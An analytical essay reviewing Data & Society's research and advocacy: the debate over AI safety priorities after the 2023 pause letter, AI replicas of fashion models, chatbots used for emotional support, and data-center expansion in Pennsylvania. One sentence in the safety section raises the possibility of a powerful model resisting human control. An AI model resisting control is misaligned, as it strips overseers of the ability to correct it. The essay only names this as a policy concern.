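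Haven and Burrell called the Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) "a clever bit of rhetoric" and wrote that its signatories assumed the tech industry should create its own benchmarks. The letter only partly supports this. The signatories did want labs to develop safety protocols during the pause, but jointly with independent experts and subject to outside audits. They wrote that decisions about AI "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", and they wanted governments to impose a pause if the labs couldn't arrange one quickly. Their other demands included new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, and liability for harm that AI causes.

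Still, Haven and Burrell had a point. The letter gives no elected body a role in writing the protocols and doesn't mention discrimination or civil rights, although it does raise propaganda and job losses. Both sides wanted government to regulate AI, and the reply exaggerates their disagreement, which was mainly about what government should deal with first.

In Platformer's *The AI industry really should slow down a little*, the journalist Casey Newton accepted several criticisms of the letter, including that it carried false signatures and that Elon Musk had funded the institute behind it. Newton still backed a pause, because AI seemed to be changing faster than society could cope.

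Others address both present harms and future catastrophes. Lazar and Nelson (2023), in *AI safety on whose terms?*, argued that safety research was too narrowly technical and that only a sociotechnical approach could limit AI's "current and potential dangers". Such an approach means studying a technology together with the people, institutions and rules around it. Alondra Nelson had led the White House's work on the Blueprint.

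In November 2023 Seth Lazar helped organise a meeting between safety researchers and people who study fairness and accountability (Stanford HAI, *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, 2024). *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, 2025) continued in this direction. Victoria Krakovna, one of the paper's co-authors, co-founded the Future of Life Institute and had signed the pause letter.

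The practical reason to do both is that many safeguards serve both purposes. A regulator with the power to demand tests and stop a release could use it against a biased hiring tool or a model that helps people make weapons. But money and attention are limited, and some work helps with only one of these problems. Checking a hiring tool for bias does not show whether a more powerful model would resist human control.

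### The argument over AI safety after 2023

Haven developed the shared-safeguards argument for a US Senate forum on "doomsday scenarios" in December 2023. Haven (2023), in *Written Statement of Janet Haven*, accepted that such a scenario is "to be sure, a risk", but wanted Congress to start with existing harms. This time Haven gave referenced examples, including racially biased medical treatment, arbitrary decisions about benefits and civil rights abuses in policing. Haven argued that laws requiring tests, transparency and the option not to use AI would deal with these harms and help the government notice new dangers.

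The plan is sensible, but the case against focusing on future threats is inconsistent, because researchers can test for some of the hypothetical threats that Haven called "unprovable and unfalsifiable". Haven went on to praise researchers for testing whether AI could help create new poisons and biological weapons.

Haven also contrasted AI with nuclear weapons, whose effects were already known when governments tried to limit them. People worried about catastrophic AI would answer that equally clear evidence could come too late to prevent the catastrophe. Haven judged that no empirical evidence justified making such scenarios the priority, but that judgment was about the AI of 2023, and later systems need a new assessment.

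Haven's criticism of "alignment", the effort to make AI behave as its developers intend, holds up better. A system can follow its developer's intentions perfectly and still harm people if the developer intends something harmful or puts profit first. Haven therefore wanted Congress to give the public a say in what AI is for.

In March 2024 Data & Society joined the American Civil Liberties Union, Mozilla, Public Citizen and others in a letter to the US commerce secretary, whose department had recently set up an AI Safety Institute. According to Data & Society, the signatories wanted the new institute's work on "AI safety" to cover the whole range of algorithmic harms, and asked that work on speculative risks not displace work on known ones.

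The July 2024 reading list supports a similar case with ten entries, including Lazar and Nelson's article, a framework for evaluating generative AI, and a critical study of the network of people who connect AI safety with existential risk. Judging by the summaries, none is an argument for putting catastrophic risk first, so the list is a good introduction to one side of the debate.

It also includes the institute's own explainer, *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy* (Chen and Metcalf, 2024), which traced the word "sociotechnical" to a coal mine in Britain after the Second World War. New machinery should have raised output, but the miners were unhappy and slowed down. They had worked in small, stable teams paid by weight, and the machines needed large crews, which broke these teams up. Researchers concluded that the owner had to consider the machines and the miners' social life together.

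Chen and Metcalf apply the same idea to AI. They call technical work such as correcting training data and finding vulnerabilities necessary but too narrow, because it suggests that a developer's responsibility ends with the technical system. They also include "catastrophic injury to humanity" among the risks that policy should reduce, a clear change of tone from the complaint about "catastrophizing" in the 2023 reply.

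Federal policy then moved away from the institute's positions. The Blueprint was not binding, and Congress didn't make it law. President Biden's executive order on AI had built on it, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and the Blueprint disappeared from the White House website. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping the word "safety," whose meaning the joint letter had tried to broaden.

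Since then, the institute has put more effort into defending states' power to regulate AI. Its *Policy Engagement* (2024), a list it has kept updating, includes a brief against banning state AI regulation and an opinion piece on Senator Ted Cruz's plan for an AI "sandbox", which would exempt companies from some federal rules. The piece calls the plan "dangerous self-regulation". In March 2026 the institute published recommendations on chatbot law. After its first three pilot impact assessments, the lab concluded that findings carry weight when news coverage or a legal mandate backs them, and that an assessment may become merely symbolic without a commitment to act on its findings.

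## Essays on generative AI: work, chatbots and data centers

Points covered insecure work long before generative AI, the kind of AI that produces text, images, sound or video. In November 2016 it published posts on gig work, including Ticona's response to the Pew survey. The newer posts are also about who has power at work. An employer can gain from AI without replacing anyone, since the possibility of replacement may be enough to hold down pay. In a 2025 podcast interview, Aiha Nguyen and Alexandra Mateescu of Data & Society discussed how employers use automation as a threat, according to Data & Society's *Our Year in Review* (2025). They also discussed how AI devalues caregiving and other kinds of labor.

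### Fashion models and their digital twins

In March 2025 the clothing company H&M announced that it would make AI replicas of real fashion models for its marketing. One promotional image shows the South Sudanese model Yar Aguer beside her digital "twin", with a line about being "in New York and Tokyo on the same day". Companies say the replicas benefit models, who can put their avatars to work. In *Fashion's Data Doubles*, Mateescu, West and Pinto (2025) found that the replicas leave models open to exploitation in an industry where they already have little power.

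Data & Society's *Fashion Data Doubles*, a later copy of the post, reports interviews with 21 models. Interviews suit a question about bargaining because models can describe what a client asked for and whether they felt able to refuse. But interviews can't show how much paid work replicas have taken away. For that, researchers would need records of bookings and fees from before and after a brand adopted replicas, and the same records from brands that didn't.

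Since June 2025, New York's Fashion Workers Act has required agencies and brands to get clear written consent before they create or use a model's replica, according to Model Alliance's *Current Research*. The Model Alliance, an advocacy group, was a partner in the study, which also looks at the law's limits. One likely limit is that models may sign because they expect to lose a booking if they refuse.

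Journalists often approach the institute's labor researchers directly. In May 2026, Vox interviewed Nguyen about the trouble employees have when employers ask them to use AI. The same month, the *Atlanta Journal-Constitution* spoke to Akanegbu about Atlanta job seekers who still face difficulties after investing in an AI literacy program. Data & Society's *Library* lists both articles under the researchers' names without mentioning a blog post, although Akanegbu had written one in January about a training program.

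### Chatbots as therapists and companions

In 2025 Vecchione, Garofalo and their colleagues interviewed people who use chatbots for emotional support. While recruiting, they encountered deception that relied on AI, a serious problem for a study based on people's own accounts. Vecchione wrote on Points about what happens when people turn to chatbots for therapy and, with Garofalo, about how chatbots change what it means to be alone or lonely.

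Meryl Ye, who worked with them, took a firmer position in April 2026. According to Data & Society's summary of Ye's essay, AI companions offer a "taste of social connection" but lack the "social nutrition" that sustains people in the long term. This may well be right, but testing it would mean following the same people for months or years, along with similar people who don't use companions.

The research reached policy debates quickly, mostly through the researchers' own efforts. Singh, Vecchione, Garofalo and Ye sent a comment to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), asking it to consider how people actually use chatbots for mental and emotional support. The FDA decides whether a product is a medical device mainly by what its maker intends it for, but people will use a general chatbot for therapy even if the company selling it never mentions therapy.

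Singh and Garofalo then argued in the magazine Undark that chatbots need guardrails to protect users' mental health. In March 2026 Serena Oduro, the institute's policy manager, published recommendations on Points addressing the gap between current legislation and how people use chatbots. The institute's staff wrote all three pieces, and anyone can send the FDA a comment, so the pieces show whom the institute wanted to influence, but not that any regulator or legislator took its advice.

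### From "The Cloud is Dead" to Pennsylvania

*The Cloud is Dead, Deadly, and Haunted* (Kneese, 2025) introduced the April 2025 series on data centers with a critique of the word "cloud". Online storage is full of dead people's data, and companies are rethinking their promise to keep everything forever. Cloud computing also contributes to military campaigns and climate damage. Kneese wanted researchers to "do more than document harms" and to learn from people who had resisted earlier industries.

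"Haunted" in the title refers to those earlier industries, including coal mining, logging and the railroads, as Data & Society's *The Cloud is Dead* explains. The link is partly physical. Large data centers need access to fiber-optic cables, which often run along railroad lines, where the route already exists and rights of way are easier to get. The institute also held a live discussion of the theme in Oakland with the journalist Alexis Madrigal and the internet researcher Xiaowei R. Wang, and released it as a podcast, *The Cloud is Dead* (2025).

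The institute began with California and Virginia, where the industry was already large. It then turned to Pennsylvania, which Data & Society's *The Hidden Costs of AI* calls "by some measures the next AI infrastructure corridor." The Pennsylvania work is the best example of a project that readers can follow from early blog posts to a full report.

### Three posts from the road

The first trip took place in November 2024, a week after the presidential election, and the post about it appeared in February 2025. The team drove from New York City to Pittsburgh in five days. In Bethlehem they met Don Young, an 87-year-old who had worked as a foreman at Bethlehem Steel for 56 years. The company once employed 30,000 people in the town, around 40% of the population at its peak. The furnaces shut down in 1995, and warehouses now fill the surrounding valley.

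Young's account is the best part of Data & Society's *Digital Infrastructures, Material Consequences*. The steel executives lived in Bethlehem, so they wanted it to be nice. The warehouse owners hide behind limited liability companies, and nobody can call them and ask to visit. Young calls a warehouse "a mystery". The post also covers the lung disease and union busting of the steel years, so it isn't simply nostalgic. But its claim that the Three Mile Island nuclear plant is "now back online" is wrong, and a reader could easily repeat it.

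*In Pennsylvania, a Nuclear Revival for an Uncertain AI Future* (Garofalo, Mukogosi and Woluchem, August 2025) explains that one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979. Constellation Energy is restarting the other, which closed in 2019 because of its operating costs. Under a deal with Microsoft, Constellation plans to have it running again by 2028 and to supply Microsoft's data centers for twenty years.

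Most of the quotations come from Eric Epstein, chair of the watchdog group Three Mile Island Alert. Epstein met the researchers in a half-empty mall and predicted that data centers would look like it in twenty years. Epstein thinks towns such as neighboring Middletown are chasing "the pirate false gold of data" after losing factories and public funding, and worries that data centers take power off the grid. The objection about the grid applies more to data centers that buy from operating plants than to Three Mile Island, whose surviving reactor has produced no power since 2019.

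The supporters get less space. One owner of a local diner hopes the plant will bring back business and jobs, but the views of the building trades union, which backs the project, appear only in summary. The residents live with the reactor, but Garofalo said in a later podcast that Microsoft's data centers aren't in the area.

*Data as Destiny in the Steel City*, a January 2026 post by Ana Carolina de Assis Nunes and Cella Sum, is about the people promoting AI in Pittsburgh. A group of industry and academic leaders called the AI Strike Team had informally renamed a mile of East Liberty, a historically Black neighborhood, "AI Avenue". The group opened its September 2025 conference with a film that mixed robot dogs with old footage of steelworkers and ended on a packed football stadium. Its chief executive, Joanna Doven, told the audience that "the future once happened here".

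De Assis Nunes and Sum argue that the film uses the word "grit" to turn decades of hardship into a selling point, and leaves out the pollution and exploitation that came with the steel industry. This is a good analysis of advertising, but they are less convincing on economics, where they call the promises "overstated" and the jobs "limited" without giving a figure.

### What "The AI Factory" added

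Data & Society published the report "The AI Factory: Data Centers, Power, and Resistance in Late Industrial Pennsylvania" on 22 September 2026. It draws on a year and a half of fieldwork, according to *Pennsylvania is a Swing-State Case Study for Data Center Politics* (Hendrix, 2026), a podcast interview with Woluchem, de Assis Nunes and the Philadelphia organizer Hannah Sassaman. Woluchem told Hendrix that the title came from an organizer they interviewed early on, who said "This here is an AI factory" and compared it to mining.

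The report's main findings continue the posts' arguments. It "finds little evidence of job growth" and warns that more data centers could repeat a long history of industry exploiting the places that house it, according to the news story quoted in SEJ's *Pennsylvania's AI Boom Is Repeating Old Patterns of Exploitation* (2026). Supporters still invoke the industrial past, as they did in Pittsburgh. Woluchem says this often fails because coal and steel remind many people of traumatic experiences.

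The emphasis had changed by the time of the report, though. In 2025 the researchers mostly met people weighing bad options. Joan Mukogosi said on a podcast that September that some residents saw a choice between a data center and a prison, and preferred the data center. The report's title mentions resistance, and Sassaman described opposition in Philadelphia and Pittsburgh, in smaller cities such as Erie and in rural counties. The researchers may have looked harder for opponents, but opposition had also grown. Several communities, including some in Cumberland and Luzerne counties, had blocked or headed off proposals by December 2025, according to Axios' *Pa. data center development powering through rising concerns* (2025).

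The team had also begun to give policy advice, not just describe. In *Pennsylvania's Power*, an April policy brief, Sum and Woluchem (2026) opposed proposed state laws that would override local decisions about data centers. They have a good case that residents should have a say in what gets built next to them, but local control doesn't deal with electricity prices. Pennsylvania belongs to PJM, a power grid that serves 65 million customers, and Sassaman told Hendrix that data centers in Virginia and Maryland already affect bills in Philadelphia. Because a town that approves a data center gets the tax revenue while households far away share the cost of the power, an authority above the town has to decide who pays.

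### The case for building them

Supporters also use the word "factory". In *Stop Calling It the Cloud. It's a Factory*, a Hudson Institute commentary, Sracic argues that developing AI closely resembles traditional manufacturing and that the public misunderstands this. Kneese also wants to drop the cloud metaphor. Calling the cloud a factory doesn't settle much, since a factory can both provide jobs and pollute a river.

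Homer City, east of Pittsburgh, is the supporters' strongest example. The coal plant there closed in 2023, and its owner is building a $10 billion gas plant on the site to supply data centers. Workers were on the site soon after the announcement, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why Western Pennsylvania is built for the AI economy*. De Assis Nunes and Sum describe the planned 3,200-acre data center campus there as the largest in the country. A developer that generates its own power addresses part of the complaint about the grid, but burning gas on that scale adds to the climate damage that Kneese wrote about.

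At a Pittsburgh summit in July 2025, President Trump announced over $90 billion of private investment in AI and energy. Reporters at the news site Technical.ly mapped every pledge and found that companies had already announced several of them under President Biden, according to Online Journalism Awards' *Pennsylvania's AI infrastructure boom*. Some of the organisers' figures also didn't match what the companies had pledged.

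Bahar and Wright (2026) write in *New evidence on data center employment effects* that debates over data centers are missing crucial data on jobs. Sassaman cited an estimate by Philadelphia's planning commission of one job for every 5,000 square feet. At that rate, the 565,000-square-foot data center that the council of Springdale, near Pittsburgh, approved in December 2025 would provide roughly 113 jobs. It would take about 265 data centers of that size to match the 30,000 jobs that Bethlehem Steel once provided in one town. Pennsylvania had just over 100 data centers of all sizes in December 2025, up from 79 that April.

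Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026) reach a more positive result for US counties in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*. Because companies may choose places that are already growing, they first measured how well each county's old geography suited it to data centers, using the terrain along long-distance cable routes and the access points to the main fiber network. They then combined this measure with the growth of large data centers outside the United States, which a boom in one American county is unlikely to cause.

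This measure didn't predict how counties did before the data center expansion, as expected of a good measure. *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* found that after the expansion began, counties with more exposure had higher total employment, construction employment, payroll and income. One doubt is that good access to fiber could also attract other businesses. The county figures also leave out costs that spread across the grid.

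These results weaken the report's claim about jobs but don't disprove it. Data centers seem to add some employment, although much of it may be temporary building work. Woluchem made that point in 2025 without giving numbers, and Goetzel, Muro and Methkupally (2026), in *Turning the data center boom into long-term, local prosperity*, largely agree. They found that the usual fast and secretive deals bring construction jobs and revenue but little lasting benefit. They also think that because companies now compete for large sites and power, regions can bargain for investments in return.

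Tax revenue depends on the same bargaining, since states often attract data centers by exempting them from taxes. Steel at its peak is also a very demanding comparison. For a town today, it is more useful to compare a data center with other possible uses of the land, such as a warehouse or a prison, and with what the state could do with the tax revenue it gives up.

The supporters' case is hardest to make on power supply. In November 2025 PJM's independent monitor warned that the grid couldn't handle more large data centers and urged federal regulators to block them. That warning supports the posts' concern about electricity better than the interviews do.

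### How the Pennsylvania work spread

The Three Mile Island post is the clearest example of a single post being picked up elsewhere. In *A Trip Through Pennsylvania's Nascent AI Data Center Industry* (McBrien, Woluchem and colleagues, 2025), an episode of the Lawfare podcast, the host read out two of Epstein's lines from the post and built questions around them. Nonprofit Quarterly also reprinted the Pittsburgh post, as *Data as Destiny in the Steel City*, and credited Data & Society.

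The researchers' later media appearances relate to work other than their Points essays. Woluchem and Garofalo were guests on *Data Centers Go Nuclear* (2026), an episode of the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, and the article named in its notes is "Pennsylvania is perfect", which they wrote for the magazine New Internationalist. In May 2026 the news site The 19th quoted de Assis Nunes on women's role in the movements against data centers, and MIT News reported on a talk by Garofalo. The quotation and the report are evidence of interest in the researchers, and only indirectly of interest in Points.

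The report got the most news coverage, but the coverage was narrower than a search suggests, because three of the items are one reporter's work. *Pennsylvania's AI Boom Is Repeating Old Patterns of Exploitation* (Hurdle, 2026) appeared in Inside Climate News on the day the report came out. Spotlight PA, a statewide newsroom, republished the story within minutes as *PA's AI boom is repeating old patterns of exploitation*, and SEJ, a society of environmental journalists, listed it two days later. Hendrix's interview wasn't a chance discovery either, since Hendrix had followed the project for some time and Hendrix's outlet, Tech Policy Press, had produced a series with the institute in 2025.

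In 2025, Pennsylvania Governor Josh Shapiro celebrated a $20 billion investment by Amazon and sped up permits. By 3 November 2026, he was "threading the needle" on data centers, the top local concern in the state according to Dodd (2026) in *Has NIMBYism Saved Data Centers in PA?*. The report was only six weeks old by then, and communities had been rejecting projects since 2025, so it should not be credited with the shift in state politics.
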